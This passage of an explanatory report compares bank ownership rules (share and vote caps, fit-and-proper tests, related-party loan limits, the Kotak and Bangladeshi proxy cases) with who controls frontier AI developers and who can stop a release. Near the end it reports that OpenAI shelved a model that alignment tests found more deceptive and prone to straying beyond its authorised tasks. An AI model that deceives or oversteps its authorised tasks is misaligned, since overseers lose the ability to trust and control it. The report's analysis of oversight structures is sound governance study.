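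MAS seems willing to be strict with DBS. After the bank's digital services failed repeatedly in 2023, MAS barred it from making non-essential changes to its technology for six months and made it hold more capital. DBS's bad loans were only about 1 percent of lending in 2025. However, Singapore's other two large banks, OCBC and UOB, have also stayed sound, and both have long had influential founding families among their shareholders. Strict supervision and reliable courts could explain why all three banks have stayed sound, even if Temasek's restraint made no difference.

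### Whether a holding company keeps politicians out

Reformers, including Nayak's committee, have often recommended that a state put its bank shares in a holding company. The company's staff can then vote the shares with the bank's long-term value in mind, and a minister who wants the bank to make a loan has to go through those staff.

Central Huijin has partly had its intended effect in China. Yang reports that it pushes its banks harder for profits and regular dividends than SASAC, the agency that owns many of China's other state companies, pushes those companies. This may be because the state had borrowed to buy Huijin and needed the dividends to repay the debt. But Huijin does not choose the banks' top executives, so it cannot protect a risk officer from the Party.

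The German state held part of IKB, one of the first German banks to need a rescue in the crisis, through its development bank, KfW. As a bank itself, KfW should have understood the risks. Its stake rose from 38 percent to 91 percent after IKB's losses, and it sold the bank in 2008.

The Malaysian government holds the country's largest banks through several state investment funds. *State Ownership and Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Lee and Hooy, 2020) cites research showing that the government has used such funds to bail out well-connected companies. A holding company can evidently expose a bank to political pressure as well as protect it.

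In these examples, the choice of people seems to matter more than who holds the shares. A holding company could protect a bank's risk governance if it chose the bank's directors itself and ministers could not easily replace the holding company's own directors. Singapore comes closest to this, but it is one country with many other advantages, and outsiders cannot see how often ministers informally convey their wishes to DBS. The evidence that holding companies protect risk governance is therefore thin. Governments are still buying banks, and Asaju reported in *Cameroon's purchases of bank stakes raise concerns* (2026) that Cameroon's purchase of a former Société Générale subsidiary that year had raised questions about its governance.

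### The case for the state as a prudent owner

A state has one good reason to be more careful than a private owner: it usually pays when a bank fails. In the earlier example of risk-shifting, the risky loans were worth 12 to the owner on average and the safe loans 11, but the risky loans also cost the deposit insurer 4. A state that owns the bank and stands behind the insurer would bear that cost too, so the risky loans would be worth only 8 to it and it should choose the safe ones.

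A state can also wait longer for returns than most investors, and some state owners have a direct duty to savers. Malaysia's Employees Provident Fund, which invests workers' retirement savings, owns about 45 percent of RHB Bank. The fund would fail those workers if it let the bank make loans to please a minister.

Some broad evidence favours state ownership, or at least does not count against it. In *State-Owned Commercial Banks*, Panizza found no sign that countries with more state ownership of banks grow more slowly, and no robust link between state ownership and the size of the financial system. Panizza also found, in *Bank Ownership and Lending Behavior*, that state banks' lending responds less to economic shocks than private banks' lending does. Steady lending helps companies survive a recession, though it could also mean that a bank keeps lending to borrowers who will never repay. Laeven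 and Levine found that state-owned banks were not significantly riskier than others.

These country averages are compatible with the evidence of political lending, because a bank can make some loans to win votes and still be useful overall. The argument is weak because the state bears the losses while a minister makes the appointments. If the developer's loan runs for ten years and the election is next spring, the minister gets the whole benefit before the first repayment is due, and a different minister will probably have to explain the loss.

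## Rules that bind the owner directly

A family or minister that controls a bank can weaken its risk committee by choosing the members. Many countries therefore also regulate owners directly, though each of the rules below has a weakness.

| Tool | Who decides | What triggers it | Usual way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on shares (Canada, India) | The law or supervisor sets it; a minister or supervisor can allow more time | A stake above the limit, or a bank that outgrows a size threshold | Putting shares in other people's names |
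| Cap on votes (India) | The law | A shareholder vote | Allies who vote the same way |
| Fit-and-proper test (EU, India) | The supervisor | Buying a large stake | Staying just below the threshold |
| Limit on loans to the owner (Basel standard) | The supervisor or the law | A loan to a related party | Nominee borrowers |
| Time limit for founder chief executives (India) | The supervisor | 12 years in the post | A loyal successor |
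| Suspended votes or forced sale (China) | The supervisor | Breaking the rules, or pledging too many shares | Hidden pledges |
| Personal liability and asset freezes (Brazil) | The law, the central bank and the courts | The bank's failure | Moving wealth away in time |

### Caps on shares and votes

Canada's limit on bank ownership depends on the bank's size. Under the *Bank Act* (1991), as amended, nobody may be a major shareholder of a bank with C$12 billion or more of equity. A major shareholder holds more than 20 percent of the voting shares or more than 30 percent of a class of non-voting shares, according to IFLR, a legal magazine. According to testimony on openparliament.ca, a stake above 10 percent in a large bank needs the finance minister's approval, while one owner can hold up to 65 percent of a medium-sized bank and all of a small one.

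A bank whose equity is 8 percent of its assets would reach the threshold at C$150 billion in assets. The family in the earlier example could keep its 60 percent until the bank reached that size, but would then have to sell two-thirds of its shares. Another section of the act lets the minister extend the deadline if markets are poor and the owner has made every effort to comply. The threshold was C$5 billion when lawmakers proposed it and C$8 billion in the Government of Canada's *Bank Act* (2007), so larger banks can have a controlling owner now than before.

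Because size is measured by equity, an owner close to the threshold can stay below it by paying out profits as dividends, which leaves the bank with less equity to absorb losses. Capital requirements limit how much she can pay out.

India's limits on bank shareholdings depend mainly on the type of owner. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI)'s *Guidelines on Acquisition and Holding of Shares or Voting Rights* allow an individual or an industrial company to hold up to 10 percent of a private bank, and most financial institutions up to 15 percent. Founders, whom Indian law calls promoters, can hold up to 26 percent once the bank has been open for 15 years, and more before that under a plan the RBI has approved. Anyone the RBI allows to hold between 10 and 40 percent must keep the shares for five years and cannot pledge them as collateral.

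A separate Indian rule stops any shareholder from casting more than 26 percent of a bank's total votes. The total includes votes the owner is not allowed to use. If the family bank were Indian and the family's 60 percent counted as one holding, the family could cast 26 votes out of every 100, and outside shareholders could cast 40. The family would still win if fewer than 65 percent of the outside shares voted. A voting cap limits an owner more when the owner also has to sell shares. If the family sold down to 26 percent, outside shareholders would have 74 votes, and the family would win alone only if fewer than about 35 percent of the outside shares voted.

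### Kotak Mahindra Bank against the Reserve Bank of India

When Kotak Mahindra Bank received its licence in February 2003, the RBI required founders to hold at least 49 percent of a new bank. Two years later it capped any single owner's stake at 10 percent. Aneja traces the long dispute over the cap in *KMB v RBI*. The bank objected that the cap contradicted the terms of its licence, but accepted a timetable for reducing the stake of its founder, Uday Kotak, and those connected with him. The RBI later relaxed the target to 15 percent.

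A merger had brought the founders' stake down to about 34 percent by 2016. The RBI then ordered the bank to reduce it to 30 percent by June 2017, 20 percent by the end of 2018 and 15 percent by March 2020. In August 2018 the bank tried to meet the 20 percent target without the founders selling any shares. It issued 5 billion rupees of preference shares, which paid a fixed dividend and carried no votes.

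This worked on paper because the RBI's limit applied to paid-up capital, which counts shares at their face value, not their market price. The percentages imply that the bank's ordinary shares had a face value of about 9.6 billion rupees, so the founders' share of the total became

30% × 9.6 / (9.6 + 5) = 19.7%

The founders would have kept every vote they had. The bank's market value was far greater than these figures suggest. In 2020 Kotak sold 2.8 percent of the bank for 69 billion rupees, and at that price 10 percent would have been worth about 240 billion.

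The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) rejected the plan, and in December 2018 the bank challenged the decision in the Bombay High Court. No private bank had challenged an RBI order in court before, according to Fortune India. The RBI also fined the bank for not supplying details of the founders' stake and of its plan to reduce that stake.

At a hearing in March 2019, the bank's lawyer offered to limit the founders to 20 percent of the votes until May 2020, arguing that the RBI was mainly concerned about concentrated power. The court replied that the matter was not that simple, according to Business Standard's *Bombay High Court defers Kotak vs RBI matter to April 1*. The two sides settled in January 2020, before the court decided the case.

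Under the settlement described in BloombergQuint's *RBI, Kotak Mahindra Bank Reach Agreement On Promoter Shareholding Tussle*, the bank's founders could cast 20 percent of the votes until the end of March 2020 and 15 percent after that. They had to reduce their shareholding to 26 percent within six months of the RBI's final approval in February 2020. They could not buy more voting shares until their stake had fallen to 15 percent, but the settlement set no deadline for reaching that level. Uday Kotak's sale of shares in June brought his stake down to about 26 percent.

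The original order had treated shares and votes as one problem. With 26 percent of the shares and 15 percent of the votes, the founders had a control gap of minus 11 percentage points, the reverse of a pyramid. They still had plenty to lose if the bank did badly, but they could no longer easily decide who sat on its board. This arrangement makes sense if a supervisor is worried about an owner's power rather than the owner's wealth.

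The Wire called the settlement more or less a win for Kotak and criticised the RBI for making an exception for one man without explaining it. The complaint about the missing explanation is fair, since other founders could not tell how to get the same terms. The RBI has since made 26 percent the general limit on founders' stakes in older banks. Its general ceiling on votes is also 26 percent, so the exception for Kotak was stricter on votes than the general rule.

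### Time limits for founder chief executives

The settlement left Kotak as chief executive, a post that gives a founder influence even when their votes are capped. The Reserve Bank of India's *Corporate Governance in Banks* (April 2021) limited the chief executives of private banks to 15 years in the post, or 12 if they were also founders or major shareholders. The RBI can extend the 12 years to 15 in extraordinary circumstances. When deciding whether to reappoint a founder, it also considers how far the founders have reduced their stake, so a founder who delays selling shares risks losing the job sooner.

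An analyst quoted in NDTV's *RBI limits single term of bank CEOs, managing directors to 15 years* saw the limits as a lesson from Yes Bank, whose founder had run it for most of its history. Kotak had already served more than 12 years, but the RBI let sitting chief executives finish their approved terms, and he stepped down in 2023.

A chief executive who has reached the limit can return only after three years without a role at the bank or its affiliates. This makes it harder to hand the job to a deputy for a few months and then take it back, but a founder can still choose a loyal successor and supervise that person as a shareholder. The limit also removes good founders, not just bad ones. Ellul and Yerramilli found that risk officers had slightly less standing under long-serving chief executives, which offers some support for a time limit, but not for 12 years in particular.

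### Deciding who may own a bank

In the European Union, a buyer must notify the supervisor before acquiring 10 percent or more of a bank's shares or votes, and again before reaching 20, 30 or 50 percent. For euro-area banks, the European Central Bank decides on a proposal from the national supervisor, and normally has 60 working days to assess the buyer. It considers the buyer's reputation and finances, the managers the buyer would appoint, whether the bank could still meet its requirements, and any suspicion of money laundering.

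The Reserve Bank of India (RBI)'s *Acquisition and Holding of Shares or Voting Rights* (2025, last updated October 2026) requires anyone acquiring 5 percent or more of a bank to show that the money comes from a credible source. From 10 percent, the RBI also considers whether the buyer could support the bank with more funds later. It adds together the holdings of the buyer, relatives, associated companies and anyone acting in concert with the buyer. A bank must also report a stake below 5 percent if it suspects that someone structured the purchase to avoid the 5 percent test.

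The bank's board gives the RBI its opinion of the buyer, and reports every year on whether each major shareholder is still fit. At the family bank, directors whom the family elected would be judging the family. But the RBI also makes its own enquiries, and its decision on a purchase binds both the bank and the buyer. The board's opinion can still be useful, provided the RBI gives it little weight when the owner controls the board.

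The head of the family would probably pass either test, because she is rich, experienced and honest, even if she is wrong about the developer's land. The tests are better at screening out buyers with criminal records or borrowed money than at screening out owners with poor judgement.

These rules are also weakest for long-standing owners, because the full assessment takes place when someone buys a stake. The Espírito Santo family, for example, controlled BES long before the family's other companies got into serious trouble. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), the standard for judging a country's supervision, addresses this by calling for banks to tell the supervisor as soon as they learn anything that may count against a major shareholder. A bank run by that shareholder may not report promptly, so the supervisor should also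 look for such information itself.

### Limits on loans to the owner

The *Core Principles* also set the main international standard for loans to owners. Under this standard, related parties include a bank's major shareholders, directors and senior managers, along with their close relatives and business interests. Related parties should not get better terms than other customers. The board should approve large loans to them in advance, without the involvement of directors who have a conflict of interest. At Mexico's Banco Serfin, by contrast, directors could vote on loans to their own companies.

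Each country should also limit these loans, require collateral for them or deduct them from the bank's capital. If a country limits only the total lent to all related parties, that limit should be at least as strict as the one for a single borrower. For private borrowers, the single-borrower limit is 25 percent of Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' equity. According to the BIS, which hosts the Basel Committee, the 2024 revision restored the reference to a combined limit and let supervisors exempt some transactions within a banking group.

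The bank in the earlier example has 8 of equity and 100 of loans. If all its equity counts as Tier 1 capital, it could lend at most 2 to the family's companies. Even if they repaid nothing, the bank would keep three-quarters of its equity. The Mexican banks that La Porta and colleagues studied made about 20 percent of their largest loans to related parties, which would almost certainly have broken such a limit.

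Under a deduction from capital, if the bank lent 4 to the family's company, the supervisor would count its equity as 4 instead of 8. To restore its capital ratio, the bank would have to raise more equity or shrink. A sole owner would in effect have to finance the loan herself, but an owner at the top of a pyramid of companies could pass much of the cost to other shareholders.

Both methods fail if the bank does not know, or does not admit, that a borrower is related, as at Saigon Commercial Bank. The *Core Principles* let a supervisor decide case by case who is related. Ukraine's central bank has criteria based on the nature of transactions as well as relationships, according to a World Bank report. Such criteria could help identify nominee borrowers, since unusually generous loan terms can be a sign that a shell company is related to the bank even if its registered owner has no apparent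 connection to it.

### Suspending votes, forcing a sale and reaching personal wealth

China's banking regulator issued measures on the major shareholders of banks and insurers in 2021. If a major shareholder has pledged more than half of its stake as collateral, neither it nor the directors it nominated may vote. Pledging matters because an owner who has borrowed against her shares keeps her votes but may be able to leave her lender with part of the loss if the bank fails. Chinese law also lets the regulator restrict a shareholder's rights, replace directors or order a controlling shareholder to sell if a bank breaks the rules and does not correct the problem.

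Suspending an owner's votes is the easiest of these powers to use quickly because, unlike a forced sale, it doesn't need a buyer, and buyers are scarce when a bank is in trouble. In India, major shareholders cannot vote until they have the RBI's approval. The *Core Principles* call for every supervisor to have the power to reverse a change of ownership that was based on false information. But a supervisor may hesitate to use such powers against an owner with political friends, and a Chinese regulator has little reason to use them against the state's own investment company.

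Brazil goes further by reaching the owner's personal wealth. When the central bank liquidated Banco Master, it also froze the assets of two companies and three executives, including the controlling owner (de Moraes, *Central Bank Intervenes & Liquidates Banco Master*). Brazilian law also makes the controllers of a failed bank jointly liable for its shortfall, even without proof of fault.

In the earlier risk-shifting example, the risky loans brought the owner 24 or nothing, an average of 12, and the safe loans brought her 11. If she had to cover the shortfall of 8 in the bad outcome, the risky loans would be worth (24 − 8) / 2 = 8 to her, and she would choose the safe ones. Even if the courts could recover only 3 from her other wealth, the risky loans would be worth 10.5, still less than the safe ones.

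This tool is better supported by evidence than the others, because Koudijs and colleagues found that New England bankers took fewer risks when creditors could claim more of their household's wealth. But a freeze comes only when the bank fails, and an owner who expects failure can move money abroad or to relatives first. Strict liability may also discourage careful people with large fortunes from owning banks, while those who have already hidden their wealth have less to fear.

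### Hidden shares in Bangladesh

All these tools work poorly if the supervisor does not know who the owner is. Bangladesh bars any person, company or family from holding more than 10 percent of a bank, directly or indirectly. In September 2026, Naya Diganta's *বেনামী শেয়ারে ইস্টার্ন ব্যাংক নিয়ন্ত্রণ* reported that central bank inspectors had concluded that Showkat Ali Chowdhury, a director and former chairman of Eastern Bank, controlled 20.48 percent of it.

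According to a court petition reported by Manab Zamin (2026), a Bangladeshi newspaper, his family directly holds 9.99 percent. The inspectors attributed most of the rest to a company called Arusha & Co. It started in 2001 with 100,000 taka of capital, less than $2,000 at the time, and held a significant number of Eastern Bank shares within 17 days of registering. By the time of the inspection, it held 9.97 percent of the bank, worth more than 3 billion taka, and no shares in any other company.

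On paper, Naimul Haque, who worked for one of Chowdhury's businesses, originally owned 95 percent of Arusha, and Chowdhury's sister-in-law owned the other 5 percent. The inspectors found nothing in Haque's tax records that could explain how he had paid for his stake. These remain allegations, and no court has decided whether the shares are really Chowdhury's.

Both the family's direct stake and Arusha's were just below the legal limit. A supervisor could routinely check for this by listing every shareholder with between 9 and 10 percent of a bank and asking where the money for the shares came from. Some shareholders would have good answers, since an honest investor may also want to own as much as the law allows.

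Inspectors recommended legal action, but months later the central bank had taken no effective steps, Naya Diganta reported. Chowdhury was still chairman when Eastern Bank held its annual meeting on 11 June 2026 (EBL, 2026). The country's financial intelligence unit had frozen his and his family's bank accounts the year before (BSS, *BFIU freezes Showkat, family's accounts for another month*, 2025).

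In October 2026 a small shareholder took the matter to the High Court. The court asked the central bank to explain why its inaction was not unlawful, and gave it 15 days to hand over the inspection report and 30 days to decide on the shareholder's request for action, according to bdnews24 (2026), a Bangladeshi news site. Stronger courts do not always mean weaker rules for owners, since this court pressed a slow supervisor to enforce its own limit, while the lawsuit in the Kotak case helped an owner get easier terms.

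The central bank had already tightened the rules in September. bdnews24's *নিট সম্পদের বেশি অর্থে ব্যাংকের শেয়ার কিনতে পারবে না কোম্পানি* (2026) reports that a company can no longer hold bank shares that cost more than its net assets, and that existing holders have six months to comply. The limit would have stopped a company with 100,000 taka of capital from building a large stake with other people's money. It may do less to restrict old stakes, because it compares the original purchase price with net assets that may have grown for decades.

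### How a group took 72 percent of a bank with a 10 percent limit

Bankers and analysts told bdnews24 that the central bank had the S Alam Group in mind. This Bangladeshi conglomerate gained control of Islami Bank, the country's largest Islamic bank, in 2017. Financial intelligence unit investigators later linked 72 percent of the bank's shares to the group through 22 proxy shareholders, according to TBS's *Shell firms and loans*. They found that loans from Islami Bank had paid for a substantial part of the purchase.

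An owner who buys a bank with the bank's own money has little to lose if it fails, so the usual argument that a large stake makes an owner careful does not apply. Fit-and-proper tests that cover the source of funds address this problem, but only if the supervisor checks the buyer's answers. At Islami Bank, companies that had helped pay for the shares later became some of its largest defaulters. The biggest owed 130 billion taka in bad loans.

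The central bank could have suspected a breach of this size without a subtle investigation. TBS calls the case regulatory capture, in which the authorities "watched or looked away". The Pak Banker (2024) reported that the central bank replaced the boards of several other banks in August 2024, shortly after the government fell. The High Court has since suspended voting rights and dividends on the disputed Islami Bank shares. There is also a petition for the court to confiscate the shares. These measures are strong, but they came years after the group had used its control to borrow.

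### What a bank loses when it loses its owner

The evidence on whether caps make banks safer is mostly indirect. Laeven and Levine's results suggest that a cap could make a bank somewhat safer if large stakes cause the extra risk. They estimate that stricter capital rules stop reducing risk when the owner's stake reaches about 30 percent, just above India's 26 percent limit for founders, but these estimates are too rough to justify an exact number.

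None of Canada's large banks failed in the 2007–2008 crisis, and the country's rule that large banks be widely held may have helped. But most of the large American banks that Caprio and colleagues examined were also widely held, and several of their peers needed rescuing. A bank without a controlling owner still needs someone to restrain its managers.

A cap on shareholdings can remove the owner who was monitoring the bank's risks. López-Puertas Lamy found that large owners limited pay that rewarded risk-taking, and a shareholder with 10 percent has much less reason to study the bank's loans than a family with 60 percent. The supervisor also loses a rich owner to call on when the bank needs capital. The Reserve Bank of India seems to recognise this drawback, since it can allow a larger stake when it is restructuring a bank. A cap can also protect poor managers by preventing anyone from buying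 enough shares to replace them.

Limiting votes more tightly than shares, as the RBI did with Kotak, leaves the owner with more reason to watch the managers. The risk committee and the risk officer also have a better chance of being heard if the founder can no longer choose the board alone. At the family bank, the developer's loan would depend on whether the family could persuade directors whom other shareholders had helped to elect. This approach would be worth testing at other banks, but one well-run bank with a famous founder is a poor basis for a general rule.

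## Who controls frontier AI developers, and who inside them can stop a release

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face decisions much like the one about the property developer's loan. If a new model does badly in a safety test and someone objects to releasing it, someone else may have the power to release it anyway. At several of these companies, that person is a founder with most of the votes. But a foundation controls OpenAI, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors.

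The table shows who controlled six developers in December 2026. The percentages for Meta, Alphabet and DeepSeek date from 2025.

| Developer | Shares | Who holds the votes | Who elects and removes directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Listed | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet (Google) | Listed | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half between them | Page and Brin, if they agree |
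| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Listed since June 2026 | Elon Musk, about 80% | Musk |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | Seven founders jointly, 50.1% of the general vote | A trust for four seats, the founders for three |
| OpenAI | Private | The OpenAI Foundation, in board elections | The OpenAI Foundation |
| DeepSeek | Private | Liang Wenfeng, about 84% | Liang |

### Founders with most of the votes

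The founders of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX keep control through a special class of shares with ten votes each, while the public's shares have one vote or none. With ten-vote shares, a founder needs only about 9 percent of a company's shares to have half the votes, if everyone else's shares have one vote. Zuckerberg owned about 13.6 percent of Meta's shares in 2025, nearly all of them ten-vote shares, so his part of the vote was about

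10 × 13.6 / (10 × 13.6 + 86.4) = 61%

Zuckerberg's control gap was therefore about 47 percentage points, wider than the Brazilian average in Caprio and colleagues' data. He did not need a pyramid of companies to create it.

At Alphabet, neither founder alone holds a majority of the votes, and neither is chief executive. If Page and Brin disagreed, the other shareholders could decide a board election.

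SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, which Elon Musk also controlled. Musk had 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes before it listed, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). According to a letter from investors described by Fortune (2026), he had 79 percent control and 42 percent of the equity. Only holders of the shares with ten votes each can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he has most of those votes. These shares also elect a majority of the board by themselves, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk could therefore lose his majority of the overall vote by selling stock and still choose most of the directors.

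DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, grew out of Liang's hedge fund. He owned about 84 percent of DeepSeek, according to company records reported in early 2025, though any outside investment since then would have reduced his stake.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day, 19 November 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single special share that gives the founders 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. The share belongs to a company owned by seven founders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that any four of the seven can decide how to vote it. If they cannot form a majority, its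 votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The share expires once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The seven founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, which together make up roughly 10 percent of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. If they do, they would together bear about 2 percent of any losses but keep their majority of the general vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the stock, but their shares have no vote on general matters.

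Unlike the family's majority at its bank, the founders' majority decides only three of the seven board seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees and no claim on profits, elects the other four directors, though one of those seats requires additional approval.

The trust is therefore closer than the founders to being Anthropic's controlling owner. Like a finance minister who controls a state bank, it has votes but bears none of the losses. Unlike a minister, the trustees have no election to win, and Anthropic says the trust's rules are designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. They therefore have little reason to favour a profitable but dangerous release, but they also lose no money if they are inattentive.

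Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees themselves, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, but they must first notify the board's nominating committee. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and exempts it from the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The founders will therefore hear about new trustees in advance and can argue against them, but the notice requirement does not let them block an appointment.

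It is hard to tell how independent the trust is in practice. The founders helped select the first trustees (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

The trust can also weaken itself by leaving seats empty. In early October, before the listing, one of its four board seats had been vacant since May, which left it without a majority. The trust had elected three directors and shareholders had elected three, and the chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

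### The foundation that controls OpenAI

OpenAI has no founder with voting control. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26 percent of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's own directors choose their successors. In August 2026, Wiredesk's *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO, plans super-voting shares to shield founders* (2026) reported that OpenAI had put off its stock market listing until 2027.

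Many directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board, so the people who are supposed to restrain the business also help run it. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks it is hard for such directors not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problems this overlap creates. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

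### Who can block a release

Of the six developers, only OpenAI is known to have given a board committee explicit power to stop a release. Under a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Before any such halt, staff in the Safety Advisory Group assess the model's risks and recommend safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough.

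At Anthropic, the 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy left release decisions to the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then informed the board and the trust. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit mandate to refer these decisions to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both elected by the trust. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence releases mainly through their choice of directors.

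The other companies' published policies leave the decision with management. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, assigned it in its Frontier Safety Framework (2025) to internal councils, which review and approve the company's plan when a model nears a dangerous capability. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) gave the decision to a group of senior leaders, and xAI's Risk Management Framework (2025) made individual staff members responsible for particular risks.

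| Developer | Who reviews a risky release | Reports to | Power over the release | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive | Advises | Management |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Foundation's board | Can block | Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, by informing them | Decided jointly with the chief executive in 2025 | Board |
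| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Board | No known power to block | Board, or the trust by removing them as directors |
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind's and Google's internal councils | Management | Approve safety plans | Management |
| Meta | Senior leaders | Zuckerberg | Can delay or refuse | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | Staff responsible for each risk | Management | No known power to block | Management |
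| DeepSeek | Nobody publicly known | | | |

OpenAI's committee can block a release, so it formally has more power than a bank's risk committee, which only advises the board. Altman cannot dismiss the OpenAI committee's members by himself. However, the committee depends on the company's staff for test results, and blocking a release may mean contradicting a chief executive who has already judged the model safe.

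Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest match to a bank's chief risk officer. Under the Basel guidance, a risk officer should not have a second job, but Jared Kaplan, who became the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is also Anthropic's chief science officer and one of its seven founders. At the offer price, his 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. He is probably harder to push aside than a salaried risk officer, since he helps decide how the founders vote. But he would have to object to models that his own research helped produce, and his fortune depends on their success.

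At Meta, SpaceX and DeepSeek, an employee who objects to a release is in much the same position as the risk officer at the family bank, because nobody inside the company can overrule the founder. Alphabet differs a little because its founders, Page and Brin, do not run it. But its council members work for the chief executive, and Page and Brin can replace the board that oversees the chief executive.

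### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and no shareholder could overrule it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker recounts that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

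The board made the formal decision, but the staff and investors determined the outcome. Altman had no controlling stake, so a study that measured his power by his votes would have found that he had none. The company's value lay largely in people who could leave within days, and the board had given them little explanation for its decision. Yes Bank's staff could not have kept Rana Kapoor in his job by threatening to resign, because the Reserve Bank of India decided whether he stayed.

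This history is weaker evidence about stopping a dangerous release, because the directors removed a popular chief executive and barely explained why. Staff might react differently if a committee delayed one model and showed them the test results.

OpenAI's later reforms do not fully solve the problem the episode exposed. The old board already had the legal power to dismiss Altman, so a clearer statement of that power would not have helped it. The memorandum with California's attorney general may do more, because it gives a public official grounds to intervene if the company ignores the foundation's committee.

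### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal, cited in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026), reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

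The decision shows that a poor test result can stop a planned release at OpenAI, but it is less clear who stopped this one. Under the company's rules, Altman or the person he designated would have decided, unless the Safety and Security Committee stepped in. If Altman took his staff's advice, the case shows that they can persuade him, but not that anyone can overrule him. Similarly, a cautious founder at a bank might turn down the developer's loan when the risk officer objects and still have the power to approve the next one.

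Shelving the model probably also hurt OpenAI less than it first appeared, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. It would be harder to hold back a model for a year while competitors sold something similar. Still, OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, so this may not have been an isolated setback.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

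On 9 October 2026, less than two weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

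The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, and responded that talking to METR was part of the job. The two accounts could both be partly true, because a company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and still apply it more strictly to people whose messages are inconvenient. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened here without seeing the messages and knowing how OpenAI treated similar cases.

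The company decided what its policies allowed and who had to leave. The foundation's power to appoint and remove directors does not cover ordinary staff, and it is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee had any say. The researchers were no worse protected than most of a bank's risk staff, because special protections against dismissal apply mainly to the chief risk officer.

The dismissals matter to the committee because it depends on researchers like these to find problems with a model. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, the committee can still block a release but will hear fewer reasons to do so.

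### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause the training or release of a model if it lacked the safeguards that the model's risks required. This commitment applied regardless of what competitors did, and Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone while other developers continued. *Time* reported that under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if it both considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

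Kaplan's argument has some merit, because a careful company that pauses could lose customers to a less careful one. But a commitment to pause is most valuable when competitors are moving fast, and Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that they would. In November 2026 the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a statement, signed by more than 1,000 people, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organisers cited the dropped commitment among their reasons.

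The policy's rules had let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, which the board could approve after consulting the trust. Both executives were founders, and the trust had no veto. The trust had gained the right to elect a majority of the board only that month, Zinner reports. It did not appoint Narasimhan until April, so it had chosen at most three of the directors on the board in February. It could have responded by removing directors it had elected, but there is no public sign that it tried.

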